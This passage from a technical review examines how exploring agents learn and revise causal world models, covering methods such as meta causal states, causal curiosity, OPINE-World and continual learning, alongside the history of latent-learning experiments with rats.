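This definition limits what the agent can represent. The agent isn't told which meta state it is in and must be able to infer it from its current observation. If a locked door and an unlocked one look identical, C must put them in the same meta state, unless the robot's observations include something like the result of its last push. Light and heavy doors would also share a meta state, because pushing affects both, and a change in the strength of an effect doesn't count as a new meta state if the arrows stay the same.

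Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent can recover the true meta states, apart from their names. The proof assumes that if the agent wrongly merges data from several meta states, the single graph it learns will contain every arrow that exists in any of those states, and no others. Merging can therefore add arrows to a state's graph but not remove them.

Suppose half the doors are locked. If the robot treats locked and unlocked doors separately, it needs one arrow for unlocked doors and none for locked doors, an average of 0.5, whereas merging them requires one arrow for every door. An agent that looks for the grouping with the fewest arrows on average will therefore keep them separate. If the agent allows for more meta states than exist, it may store the same graph twice, but the proof still guarantees that it learns the correct graph for every state.

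Zhao and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that standard methods tend to keep every arrow the data support. But merged data can also support arrows that exist in no meta state, and the theorem assumes that the learner adds none of these. If the west wing is dim and its doors are locked, dim light predicts failed pushes in the merged data. A learner could then add an arrow from light to opening, although the light has no effect on the doors in either wing.

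### How the agent chooses and checks its experiments

The agent learns by repeating a loop:

1. It converts the current state into a short list of numbers and finds the closest of several learned prototypes, each of which stands for a meta state.
2. It computes the probability of every arrow in that meta state and samples a graph.
3. It chooses the intervention with the highest curiosity reward, carries it out and records what happens.
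4. It estimates the effect of the intervention and adjusts the arrow probabilities.
5. It trains its world model to predict each variable from that variable's direct causes, with a penalty that discourages unnecessary arrows.
6. It updates the prototypes.

The curiosity reward is the agent's total uncertainty about the arrows in its current meta state:

reward = Σ H(M̂_u[i, j]), summed over all i and j

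Here M̂_u[i, j] is the estimated probability that i causes j in meta state u, and H is the entropy. An arrow with a probability of 0.5 adds 1 bit, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.99 add 0.47 and 0.08 bits. The reward shrinks as the agent becomes more certain about which arrows belong in the graph. In principle, this also avoids the noisy-television problem, because the robot gets no reward from static once it is sure that no other variable causes it.

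However, the formula as printed doesn't rank interventions, which step 3 requires. It covers every arrow in the current meta state, whichever variable the agent sets, so in the basement the pump, the water and the alarm would all get the same score. It can still favour states where the graph is uncertain. One repair would be to count only the undecided arrows that touch the variable the agent would set. The water would then score 2 and the pump and the alarm 1 each, which matches the result from the chain.

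After an intervention on variable i, the agent estimates its effect on variable j by

Δᵢⱼ = log P(next value of j | current state, do(i)) − log P(next value of j | current state)

Suppose the robot's model gives a door a 90 per cent chance of opening if the robot pushes it and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. If the robot pushes and the door opens, Δ is ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2, and the agent raises the probability of an arrow from pushing to opening. If the door stays shut, Δ is ln(0.1 / 0.9) = −2.2, and the agent lowers the arrow's probability for the current meta state.

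This adjustment depends only on the sign of Δ, so a difference of 0.01, which may be noise, counts as much as a difference of 2.2. More experiments and the penalty on arrows may correct the resulting errors, but each extra experiment takes time.

### How well the agent did

Zhao and colleagues ran most of their tests in Chemical, a simulated environment with ten objects, each in one of five colours. When the agent changes an object's colour, the change spreads to other objects along the arrows of the current causal graph. In the "Fork" version, the graph is a simple branching shape when the first object is red, and otherwise connects every pair of objects. The "Chain" version replaces the branching graph with a chain.

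The researchers then corrupted the colours of two, four or six objects with noise, to create states the agent had not met in training, and measured how accurately it predicted what would happen. They compared the full method with two versions that each lacked one part, and with several earlier methods. The best earlier method was FCDL, which also learns a separate causal graph for each of several conditions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over eight runs.

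| Environment and noisy objects | Full method | No intervention check | No curiosity reward | FCDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, 2 | 63.2 ± 13.9 | 58.2 ± 14.5 | 48.3 ± 8.2 | 57.8 ± 9.9 |
| Fork, 4 | 50.5 ± 9.9 | 51.7 ± 8.6 | 43.5 ± 5.1 | 49.3 ± 8.9 |
| Fork, 6 | 50.0 ± 8.6 | 46.0 ± 8.6 | 46.5 ± 3.7 | 47.7 ± 6.7 |
| Chain, 2 | 52.0 ± 6.6 | 47.8 ± 7.5 | 50.4 ± 8.1 | 50.7 ± 10.1 |
| Chain, 4 | 49.8 ± 4.1 | 46.2 ± 5.9 | 50.6 ± 6.8 | 48.8 ± 8.9 |
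| Chain, 6 | 49.7 ± 5.1 | 47.9 ± 6.6 | 48.7 ± 4.4 | 48.1 ± 5.9 |

The sources differ on which version scored 48.3 per cent. The results table in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* labels it as the version without "intervention verification". Zhao and colleagues' NeurIPS slides label it as the version without curiosity-driven exploration, which matches the paper's description of the parts they removed. The table above uses the slides' label.

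The full method beat FCDL in all six comparisons, but by small margins. The largest was 5.4 percentage points, and with eight runs and wide variation, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points. The six comparisons also share two environments, so they are not independent.

The evidence for the curiosity reward is strongest in Fork with two noisy objects, where removing it lowered performance by 14.9 points, about 2.6 standard errors. In Chain, the difference was never more than 1.6 points, and with four noisy objects the version without the reward did slightly better. The version without the intervention check also beat the full method once, in Fork with four noisy objects. The reward as printed cannot rank interventions, so it's unclear what produced the gain in Fork. The code may compute something else, or the agent may have benefited from reaching more informative states without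 choosing better experiments in them.

The learned causal graphs are perhaps more encouraging than the accuracy scores. The slides show the arrow probabilities learned in the condition where every pair of objects is connected, giving 45 true arrows. The full method gave 43 of them a probability above one half, while the reference method, FCDL, did so for only 27. This is a single example, and a graph where every pair is connected favors a method that tends to include too many arrows.

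The researchers also tested a simulated robot arm in an environment called Magnetic, where a box's position affects a ball's path only when both are red, because they then attract each other. The new agent earned an average reward of 3.19, compared with 2.85 for the best earlier method. The difference is about two standard errors, which is suggestive evidence of an improvement.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of meta states the agent could represent from 2 to 16. Performance dropped markedly when the agent had fewer meta states than the environment required, but extra ones did little harm. This tolerance for extra states is useful because an exploring agent can't know in advance how many conditions it will meet.

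### Variables the agent cannot set

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge two main limits. The agent cannot reach some states through any sequence of interventions, and the team has not worked out how this affects what it can learn. Interventions also use resources, but neither the reward nor the training loop accounts for a budget.

They do give a way to check which states an agent can reach. In their example, a system has two variables, each 0 or 1, and the agent can set only the first. The system swaps the two values after each intervention. Starting from (0, 0), the agent sets the first variable to 1, and the swap produces (0, 1). Setting the first variable to 1 again produces (1, 1). A robot could fill both trays of a turntable in the same way, even if its arm reached only the nearer tray.

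For larger systems, the analysis represents the current state as a vector z₀, the possible interventions as a matrix F and the system's own changes as a matrix T. The nonzero entries of (TF)ᵏz₀ correspond to the states the agent can reach after k rounds. This is more useful for explaining the problem than for solving it, because the matrices need a row and a column for every possible state, and the ten objects in Chemical have 5¹⁰ (almost 10 million) colour combinations. The agent would also need to know T, which describes how the world responds and is largely what the agent is trying to learn.

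The robot can partly solve this by looking for an indirect experiment. If it can't reach the tank with a hose, it might open a tap that drains the tank. If it can't reach the tap either, it may have to act while two causal graphs remain possible, and prefer plans that work under both.

### Experiments that expose a hidden property

Sometimes the robot knows that a cause exists but needs to find its value. For instance, two crates may look identical but differ in weight. *Causal curiosity*, which Sontakke and colleagues introduced in 2020, rewards an agent for finding actions that make such a difference visible.

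*Parameter Estimation using Reinforcement Learning Causal Curiosity* (Arana-Catania and Guo, 2025) describes an agent that tries the same sequence of movements on objects from two groups, such as light and heavy, and records each object's path. The agent earns a high reward if the paths fall into two clearly separate clusters. For example, a shove might tip light blocks over but make heavy ones rock and settle back, so their paths would show which were which. The agent doesn't need the equations of motion, and can use the same method for weight, size or friction.

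The reward is a *silhouette score*, which compares how far a path is from others in its own cluster, a, with how far it is from those in the nearest other cluster, b:

score = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a typical path is 1 unit from its own cluster and 5 units from the other, the score is 0.8. A gentle push that moved every crate similarly would score near zero.

The original experiments varied only one property at a time. Arana-Catania and Guo tested the method's limits with a simulated three-fingered robot and a cube whose mass, size and two kinds of friction could vary, along with gravity. They report that the method could refine its estimates by several orders of magnitude and their modified version was about 15 per cent more robust. It also gave positive results in cases where the properties affected one another, including one with a confounder, but failed in some complex situations where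 several properties varied at once.

When a robot shoves a crate with a fixed impulse, the distance the crate slides is proportional to 1 / (m²μ), where m is its mass and μ is its friction coefficient. A 1-kilogram crate with a coefficient of 0.4 therefore slides exactly as far as a 2-kilogram crate with a coefficient of 0.1. Repeating the shove cannot distinguish the two, however precisely the robot measures the distance. Lifting the crates would distinguish them, because the force needed to hold a crate up depends on its mass and not on friction.

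Another drawback of the modified version is that someone must supply the correct groups, because its reward adds a score for sorting the objects into them. This is possible in a simulator, but a robot alone in an unfamiliar basement would have only the clustering part of the reward.

*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* uses a similar principle to choose among many learned skills, such as pushing, lifting and turning. A skill is informative if recordings look alike when a hidden property has the same value and different when its value changes. With one matching and one non-matching recording, the agent minimises

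loss = −ln [d(same) / (d(same) + d(different))]

where d is e raised to the cosine similarity of two recordings. If a shove makes all the recordings identical, both similarities are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If lifting makes the matching recordings identical and the non-matching ones as different as possible, with a similarity of −1, the loss falls to 0.13. The robot can get matching recordings by repeating a skill on the same crate. The approach gives it a reason to switch from shoving to lifting, which it would not get from a count of how many crates it had touched.

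### Using a causal graph to guide exploration

An agent can also use a partly learned graph to decide what data to collect. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) call their version *causal exploration* in *Boosting Efficiency in Task-Agnostic Exploration through Causal Knowledge*. Their agent finds the graph's arrows with independence tests, much as CD-NOD does. It then trains a world model in which each variable depends only on the causes found so far, and continues exploring.

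To save time, the agent runs the tests on only a subset of its data. It compares examples by how each would change the world model in training, and prefers those that are representative of each new batch but differ from one another. Yang and colleagues report that this made causal discovery much faster without reducing its overall accuracy. They also prove that using the causal graph speeds up learning for a linear model under certain conditions.

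The agent's reward combines prediction error with learning progress on a separate set of test data:

reward = (η / 2) × squared prediction error + β × (test error before training − test error after training)

The weights η and β determine whether noise distracts the agent. Suppose η = 1, and static produces a squared error of 2 but no improvement, so the reward for watching it is 1. A new door produces a squared error of 1 and an improvement of 0.2. With β = 1, the reward for the door is 0.7, so the agent watches the static. With β = 5, the reward for the door is 1.5, so the agent goes to the door.

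Neither part of this reward refers to a particular arrow in the causal graph, so the graph helps the agent learn from its data more than it helps the agent design experiments. Yang and colleagues can do without targeted interventions partly because they assume that all the relevant variables are visible, that there are no hidden common causes, and that every arrow runs from one time step to the next. The order of events then determines the direction of each arrow, so the agent only has to learn which arrows exist.

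Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL*, combine a causal graph with empowerment. Their method, ECL, has three stages. The agent first gathers varied data and learns two ways of predicting the next state, a "dense" one that uses every variable and a causal one that uses only the causes in its graph. It then explores so as to maximise

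empowerment according to the causal model − empowerment according to the dense model

and uses the new data to correct the graph. Finally, it learns a task.

In practice, the agent simplifies the calculation by looking for actions whose results the two models predict differently. This can test the graph. If the dense model has learned a link between corridor lights and opening doors that the causal model has dropped, their predictions will differ most in unusual lighting. The robot would then have a reason to push doors in the dark, and the results would show which model was right.

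During the task stage, ECL adds a curiosity reward for places where the dense model fits the real outcomes better than the causal one, which suggests that the graph is missing an arrow. Across six environments and three methods of causal discovery, Cao and colleagues report that ECL produced more accurate graphs, learned faster and reached better final performance than other causal methods. These results are some evidence that exploring and learning the graph can help each other. But like a reward for disagreement between models, this reward misses any mistake that both models share.

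### When the agent's model misses the important details

An agent that plans its experiments in a world model depends on that model to predict their results. *Surgical Interventions for Causal Exploration with LLM-Based Agents* (Mercier, 2025), a master's thesis at TU Delft, shows how this dependence can cause problems. A *surgical intervention* changes the mechanism for one variable and leaves the others alone. Mercier's agent, Causalforge, looks for an extra action before the one it has planned. For example, it might open a microwave door before trying to switch the microwave on, to see whether the door makes a difference.

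Causalforge uses a language model to propose extra actions to take before a planned action. For each candidate, an existing causal world model, BISCUIT, predicts the state after the extra action and then the state after the planned action. Causalforge accepts the candidate if it changes the result of the planned action but affects nothing unrelated.

Mercier tested this in a simulated kitchen. On 154 examples, BISCUIT's predicted images looked much like the real ones, with a similarity score of 0.867 out of 1. Some of the largest errors were harmless, such as missing reflections on metal, but the rest clustered around details that mattered for cause and effect, such as whether a burner was on, whether an egg was on the counter and what the agent was holding. These details cover few pixels, so errors in them barely affect the overall score.

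Most of the error arose before BISCUIT predicted anything. When it only compressed and reconstructed an image, the similarity was 0.871, almost the same as for its predictions. Its image encoder reproduced walls and cabinets well but sometimes showed a burner as on when it was off. A robot with the same fault might model a corridor almost perfectly but miss the small lamp that shows whether a door is locked. No choice of experiment would solve this problem, because the robot couldn't see the result.

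Causalforge found a valid surgical intervention in 59 per cent of the cases where one was available, but it found only two kinds, involving the egg and the microwave door. In 20 runs on its own, it averaged about 17.5 on an exploration score. This score was based on the skills it learned and the objects and combinations it discovered. The same agent without surgical interventions scored just under 19. A version that used BISCUIT's predictions only to check its planned actions scored about 22, as did a simpler agent with no causal model. When each agent worked with a partner and could communicate, all four scored about 30.

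These results are weak evidence about whether surgical interventions are a good way to learn. The kitchen allowed few interventions, each one used up a step, and the score did not measure causal knowledge. Causalforge also never used its experiments' results to update BISCUIT, so its causal model stayed the same.

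## Revising the model without losing what still holds

An agent that updates its causal model after an experiment has to decide how much of the model to change. It can revise the probabilities for one mechanism, add an arrow to the causal graph, or add a new variable.

### New probabilities

Suppose 900 of the robot's first 1,000 pushes on unlocked doors succeeded, so its model gives a push a 90 per cent chance of success. The doors then swell in a damp winter, and only 90 of the next 120 pushes succeed. The model already allowed for some failures, and no variable that the robot records predicts which pushes will fail, so the robot only needs to change the probability of success in its door-opening mechanism.

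Averaging these pushes with the old ones would give an estimate of 88 per cent, when the true rate is now about 75. Karia, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Exploration for Generalizable Planning and Learning in Non-Stationary Settings*, avoided this error with Pearson's chi-square test, which compares the counts of each outcome with the model's predictions:

χ² = sum over outcomes of (observed − expected)² / expected

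The old estimate predicted 108 openings and 12 failures, but the robot got 90 and 30, so χ² = 18²/108 + 18²/12 = 30. If the old rate still held, a value above 3.84 would occur only one time in twenty, so the robot replaced the old estimate with 90 / 120. Karia and colleagues' agent began testing an action once it had more than 100 observations of it and repeated the test after every further observation, so its false alarm rate was probably higher than one in twenty.

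One experiment tested this approach on a task with two levers. At first, one lever led to the goal 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. The rates then changed to 10 and 90 per cent. Over 2,000 steps, half before the change and half after, the agent reached the goal about 1,550 times. A second agent relearned its model only after seeing an outcome the model ruled out. Both levers could still succeed or fail after the change, so it never saw such an outcome and kept pulling the lever that had become worse. It reached the goal about 950 times. An agent that always knew the better lever would have averaged about 1,700.

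### New arrows

Now suppose the managers fit card readers, so that a door opens on 90 per cent of pushes if the robot is carrying a key card and never opens otherwise. The robot already records whether it has a card, but its causal graph has no arrow from the card to the door. If it carries the card on half its trips, it could lower its estimate to 45 per cent and match the overall success rate. But that estimate would be badly wrong for every push, and the robot would have no reason to fetch the card.

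The robot has evidence for a new arrow in its causal model when it can predict a mix of successes and failures by sorting them by something it already records. Sorting shows only an association, so the robot should also try the same door with and without the card.

Karia and colleagues' agent planned such tests itself. Its model listed each action's required conditions and possible effects. When a result contradicted an entry, the agent kept the rest of the model unchanged and formed rival versions that differed only in that entry, such as one in which the door needs a card and one in which it does not. A planner then looked for a course of action that would have different results under the two versions.

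In 2024, the researchers described this as the first known approach to use uncertainty about a logic-based probabilistic model to guide exploration while the environment changed. They tested it in four standard planning domains, with five tasks per domain and 100,000 steps per task. Between tasks, they altered a randomly chosen action. In three domains, the method completed significantly more tasks than an agent that relearned its whole model after each contradiction. In the elevator domain, the relearning agent used up its budget on actions irrelevant to the task and did worse than a standard learner with no model. The fourth domain had only two actions, so relearning everything took little effort and focused repair gave hardly any advantage.

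The agent focused this exploration only after finding a contradiction. To find the first one, it took random walks, which it began only when its model contained no route to the goal or it had failed more than ten times. A robot built this way could miss a newly unlocked shortcut for as long as its usual route worked.

### New variables

Sometimes no variable that the robot records distinguishes its successes from its failures. Suppose a guard in another building locks and releases all the doors in a corridor with one switch. If two doors were each shut half the time, independently of each other, the robot would find both shut on a quarter of its visits. With a shared switch, it finds both shut on half. When failures occur together and no recorded variable explains them, they suggest a hidden cause.

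A robot that considers only new arrows may use another variable in place of the switch. If the guard usually releases the doors in the morning, the robot might add an arrow from daylight to the doors. Its predictions would be good until the guard changed shifts. It might also try to open the doors by turning on the lights, which would not work.

### When every model the agent considers is wrong

An agent that chooses experiments for their information gain needs at least two models that predict different results. If it is certain of one wrong model, it expects to learn nothing from any experiment, including the one that would expose the mistake. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, study this problem formally. Their agent assigns probabilities to causal models and values each action by

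value = expected payoff now + δ × expected value of continuing with updated beliefs

where δ, between 0 and 1, discounts the future. The agent calculates both expectations using only the models it considers possible.

Halpern and colleagues describe a tribe that performs a ritual before every dawn, believing that the sun would not rise without it. Skipping the ritual once would refute the belief. But the tribe is certain that the sun would not rise, so it expects to learn nothing by skipping the ritual and to receive a payoff of 0 instead of 9. It therefore performs the ritual, and the sun rises as predicted. Halpern and colleagues call this a *steady state*, in which the action that looks best to the agent produces results that leave its beliefs unchanged. A robot that always radios a guard before pushing a door could be stuck in the same way if the door was never locked.

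Their other example is a governor in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. People began breeding cobras to collect the money, many escaped, and the cobra population grew. In the formal version, the governor expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but gets −5 and has to revise the model. The governor was no more curious than the tribe, but acting on the mistaken model happened to expose the mistake.

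When chance affects the results, a mistaken agent may never settle on one belief. Suppose the robot believes that one of two routes works 75 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, but doesn't know which is which. In fact, both work 50 per cent of the time. When it uses the right-hand route, it succeeds on half its trips, which suggests that the left-hand route is the better one. Each pair of one success and one failure raises the odds that the left-hand route is better by a third. The robot eventually switches to the left-hand route, where its results favour the right-hand one, and it goes on switching forever.

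Neither model rules out a success or a failure, so the robot never abandons either. More data won't help if the robot only compares the two models with each other. A chi-square test of each model against the whole record would reveal that neither fits, because each predicts a 75 per cent success rate on a route where the actual rate is 50 per cent.

Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent that suspects it is unaware of something. It can't say what is missing, but it guesses the chance, ξ, that an action will produce a result it can't explain, and the value, v*, of making such a discovery:

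value = ξ × v* + (1 − ξ) × usual value

Suppose the robot's familiar route is worth 10 and can't surprise it. An odd-looking door is worth 8 according to its models, with a 10 per cent chance of a surprise. If v* is the value the robot assigns to a surprise, it will try the door when 0.1v* + 7.2 is more than 10, so v* must exceed 28. If the familiar route were worth 20, v* would have to exceed 128.

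Such an agent explores mainly when its known options are poor. That is a drawback for the proposal, whose purpose is for the agent to find its mistakes before they cause harm. Halpern and colleagues also give no rule for choosing ξ or v*, and an agent that sets them too low will behave like the tribe. Their analysis assumes that the true causal model never changes, so it does not cover beliefs that were once correct but are now outdated.

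### Adding a hidden variable after a surprise

After a surprise, the agent needs a way to add what its model was missing. *Active Causal Structure Learning with Latent Variables* (De los Riscos and Corbacho, 2024) demonstrates one such method with a simulated robot that knew how to approach a target but had never encountered a fence it could see through. The gaps in the fence were 0.5 units wide and the robot was 0.75 units wide, so it saw the target, drove forward and hit the fence.

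The robot measures surprise by

surprise = |−log p − H| / s

where p is the probability it gave to what happened, H is the entropy of its prediction, and s is the standard deviation of −log p. If a result is both surprising and worse than expected, the robot suspects a hidden cause. It then checks which of its observations were surprising. Here they were its touch sensor, which detected the fence, and its distance from the target, which stopped shrinking. The robot adds a hidden variable that is either on or off, with arrows from the present values of those two observations and to their next values. To estimate the new probabilities, it alternates between guessing when the variable was on and recalculating the probabilities from those guesses.

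The table gives the learned chance that the touch sensor will detect the fence at the next step.

| Sensor detects the fence now | Before the revision | Hidden variable off | Hidden variable on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.138 |
| Yes | 0.327 | 0.327 | 0.704 |

The old probabilities still apply when the variable is off, so the robot kept what it had learned in open space. It also began to sidestep around the fence.

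The demonstration covered one task and one hidden variable, and the researchers chose the pattern of arrows in advance. They also assumed that a bad surprise came from a hidden cause, not chance. A door that sticks on 5 per cent of pushes would score 4.4 every time it stuck, far above the usual significance limit of 1.96. A robot in a real warehouse might therefore invent a hidden variable to explain ordinary noise. The researchers report this kind of problem with noisy sensors in their later work. They were developing a way for the robot to explore situations similar to the one that surprised it, but the 2024 paper does not test that method.

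### OPINE-World: exploring where concepts are missing

In *OPINE-World*, Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) built an agent that looks for gaps in its own list of objects and rules. It plays the puzzle games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which come without instructions. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes a Python program that predicts the result of each action, along with notes in English about possible rules. The agent also keeps a table of what happened each time it acted on an object, grouped by action, object type and context.

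These games contain no randomness, so mixed results mean that the agent's description is missing something. In one example, the agent presses "right" ten times, and the player moves six times and stays put four times. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent's uncertainty about this action is 0.98. If the agent divides the cases by whether there is a wall to the player's right, all six moves fall in one group and all four failures in the other. The average uncertainty drops to 0.59 and approaches zero as further results fit the same pattern.

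Dividing the cases this way amounts to adding an arrow from the wall to the player's movement. The language model can also add a variable by writing a function that computes "wall to the right" from the picture. However, mixed results may instead mean that the agent has treated two kinds of object as one or lost track of an object. The agent therefore accepts a revised program only if it reproduces the recorded results of the agent's earlier actions. This check also stops a revision from breaking a rule the agent has already learned.

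The table guides exploration by ranking object-action pairs that have few or mixed results. The full agent completed 20 of the 25 games and scored 78.4 on a measure that compares the agent's number of actions with people's. A version without the table completed 12 games and scored 58.2. It often kept rearranging familiar objects and never tried the interaction it needed. When the researchers limited each game to 400 actions, the full agent scored 66.0 and the version without the table scored 53.0. Adding occasional random exploration to that version lowered its score to 39.5.

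This partly solves the tribe's problem. The agent is interested in an untested action because it lacks evidence about it, so it stays interested even when the program predicts the result with certainty. A table of this kind would show that nobody had ever skipped the ritual. But the agent can list only the objects and actions it has already recognised, and Courtis and colleagues acknowledge that a model that agrees with past data may still be wrong about objects the agent has never visited.

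They also measured how much of the program the agent had to rewrite after a change. When they altered the direction in which sliding doors moved, the full agent changed an average of 4.8 lines of code, while an agent that had to keep all its rules in one function changed 314.4. The advantage almost disappeared when new levels introduced new objects and rules, where the two agents averaged 107.5 and 115.7 lines. This supports the idea that a modular model needs little rewriting, but only if the change is local.

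The notes also helped. They recorded rejected explanations and the evidence against them, so the agent did not have to work out again why it had adopted a rule. In one game, the agent needed an average of 217 actions to clear the first three levels with the notes and 438 without them, over five runs each.

A warehouse would be harder for this agent, because a door that sticks at random would keep it looking for a cause, as in the noisy-television problem. The agent also takes a lot of computation to run, since a single game could use up to 2 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes.

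### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

OPINE-World's agent stores its rules as code, so it can edit one without changing the others. In a neural network, catastrophic forgetting occurs because each weight contributes to many predictions. For example, training on west-wing doors alters weights that also predict how east-wing doors behave, and without data from the east wing, nothing corrects the resulting errors.

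*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) contrasts forgetting with *loss of plasticity*, in which earlier training gradually makes a network less able to learn. A robot that has lost plasticity will struggle to learn the north wing, however much data it collects there. Preventing one problem can cause the other, since freezing every weight stops forgetting but also stops learning.

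A drop in performance does not always mean that the robot has forgotten something useful. If the locks have changed, it should overwrite its old predictions about them. It may also remember how both wings work but fail to recognise which one it is in. Some losses are temporary. In the *stability gap*, performance on old tasks falls sharply when new training begins and later recovers. Tests at the end of training would miss this drop, but a robot that learns while making deliveries would make mistakes until its performance recovered.

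### Separate modules, replay and context

One remedy is to store different knowledge in different parts of the network. PackNet, one of the methods that Meinert and colleagues review, removes the less useful connections after each task, freezes those that remain and uses the freed capacity for later tasks. This protects old skills well, but the agent cannot revise a frozen part, and the spare capacity eventually runs out. Other methods add a new module for each task, so the network keeps growing. Many of these methods also need someone to tell the agent when the task has changed. An agent with a causal model could instead divide its network by mechanism, with one module for locks and another for floors, so that new locks would require changes only to the lock module.

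*Replay* mixes stored experience with new data during training. In experiments that cycled through several tasks, an agent trained with a replay method called CLEAR kept its earlier skills and learned an additional task about equally fast early and late in training. The experiments did not test what happens when old behaviour becomes wrong. Replay could then do harm, because the robot would keep training on 1,000 stored pushes from before the locks changed, as if the doors were still open. It would have to discard its records of the locks and keep those of the floors, so it would first need to know which mechanism had changed.

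Neither remedy directly restores a network's ability to learn. Continual backpropagation does this by resetting the units that contribute least, but it has no mechanism for protecting old skills that the agent is not currently using. Anand and Precup designed PT-DQN to balance learning with retention. It adds a slowly changing estimate of what usually holds to a fast one that corrects for present conditions. It worked when rewards changed during an uninterrupted run on a schedule hidden from the agent, but it estimates the value of actions rather than learning a world model.

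A third option leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts recent evidence in its context, the input it receives before each decision. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents of this kind. A robot might use a record of its last fifty pushes to infer that the west wing is locked today. The robot can respond without retraining, so new evidence can't damage the weights.

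The difficulty is then choosing what the context should contain. Space is limited, and evidence from before a change can mislead the agent, but it may also become useful again. If the guards lock the west wing only on Mondays, a robot that deletes Monday's record on Tuesday will have to rediscover the locks the following week. Run and Ding therefore argue that an agent must judge whether old evidence fits present conditions, not just whether it resembles the current situation or once led to high rewards. Even with the right context, a robot with fixed weights can use new evidence only in ways its training prepared it for, so a lock unlike any it met in training may still require changing the weights.

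## Using what was learned without reward on later tasks

When the robot finds a key card a week before any delivery requires it, the discovery helps only if the robot can still use it when the delivery comes. Psychologists argued for decades about whether rats can learn something without reward and use it later, and their experiments inspired much of the recent work on machines.

### Rats in unrewarded mazes

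In 1929, Blodgett ran hungry rats through a maze with six T-shaped junctions. One group always found food at the end and learned the maze at the expected pace. Another group found the food box empty and on the seventh day still entered as many blind alleys as on the first. Blodgett then put food in the box, and almost immediately this group made as few errors as the first group, according to Croake's (1973) critical review of such experiments, *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento*.

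Tolman and Honzik ran a longer version in 1930, with one trial a day. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* charts the results for three groups of hungry rats over 22 days. One group always got food, one never did, and one first got it on day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* describes how the third group's errors fell sharply on day 12, when it did as well as the group that had always got food. One meal could hardly have taught the rats the whole route, so they must have learned much of it earlier.

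Most psychologists at the time thought that learning strengthened connections between what an animal senses and what it does. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of the debate, their favourite analogy was a telephone switchboard. In 1948, Tolman argued instead that rats build a "cognitive map" of the maze and use it once there is something worth reaching. A broad map would still help if the starting point or the route changed, unlike a narrow map with only one path to the goal.

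### How reinforcement theorists replied

Reinforcement theorists, who held that learning requires a reward, answered that the unfed rats had received small rewards. Escaping from a blind alley might be one. Meehl and MacCorquodale proposed that these rats formed a slightly stronger habit of taking the correct path than of entering a blind alley. Finding food then made the maze itself arouse a drive for food, which multiplied both habits:

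tendency to act = habit strength × drive

Suppose two habits have strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, and drive multiplies both. With a drive of 1, the resulting tendencies differ by only 0.1, which random variation could hide. If food raises the drive to 5, they differ by 0.5, and errors drop suddenly even if the animal has no map. Clark Hull, a leading reinforcement theorist, added a similar incentive factor to his theory.

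Blodgett's design could not rule this out. *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (1957), a doctoral thesis, points out that his groups differed in drive as well as maze experience. Reynolds's later repetition also showed that unfed rats visibly learn to avoid blind alleys. Croake counts that repetition and one by Meehl and MacCorquodale as failures to reproduce Blodgett's result, possibly because they used dry food instead of wet mash. However, Croake also lists six experiments of this type that succeeded.

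Other experiments are harder to explain by habit. In 1949, Seward let rats explore a T-shaped maze for half an hour on each of three days. After a last short exploration, he put each rat into one of the end boxes, where it found food for the first time, and then moved it to the start. Most of the rats went to the side where they had been fed, while rats that had not explored the maze did no better than chance. No rat had walked to food in that maze before, so a stronger food drive alone would not favour one turn over the other. The rats that had explored seem to have combined two facts learned separately, that a certain turn leads to a certain box and that the box contains food.

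Tolman and Gleitman found something similar using shocks. They rewarded rats equally often at both ends of a maze, then took the end boxes to another room and shocked each rat in one of them. Back in the maze, 22 of 25 rats chose the end with the other box.

These results support the idea that animals can reuse what they have learned for a new purpose, but the evidence that they learn a full map is weaker. In the 1957 thesis, exploration helped rats in a maze with blind alleys but not in one built from hexagons, where every path led somewhere. A map should have helped in both. The thesis concluded that the rats had mainly learned to avoid blind alleys, although a small experiment can easily miss a real difference.

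Tolman's "sunburst" experiment was a more direct test of cognitive maps. After 56 rats had been trained on an indirect route to food, the route was blocked to see whether they would take a new shortcut. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of shortcutting. The original rats could also have found the shortcut by heading for a lamp behind the food. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and criticised their recurring claim that the maze experiments had proved reward unnecessary for learning.

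In other experiments, researchers trained hungry or thirsty rats in mazes containing something they did not currently want, such as food for a thirsty rat. They then made the hungry rats thirsty, or the reverse, and tested whether the rats knew where to find what they now needed. Croake lists six positive results and eleven negative ones, and suggests that a strong need distracted the rats from everything else. Rats did better if they had explored beforehand or if the original reward had stopped for a while. A delivery robot might likewise learn more about the building when it has no delivery to make.

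### Why an agent explores and what it keeps

Latent learning, which is easy to confuse with intrinsic motivation, concerns what an agent retains and can use later. Intrinsic motivation concerns why the agent explores. A robot could explore for an intrinsic reward and retain only a habit of visiting rooms that used to be interesting. Another could remember a fire extinguisher it passed on a delivery, even if it had no intrinsic motivation. The proposal needs both abilities, and success at one is not evidence of the other.

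A *successor representation* is one way to build latent learning into an agent. It stores M(s, s′), the number of times the agent expects to visit state s′ after starting in s, with later visits counting for less. When rewards appear, the agent can calculate the value of each state at once:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × r(s′), summed over all s′

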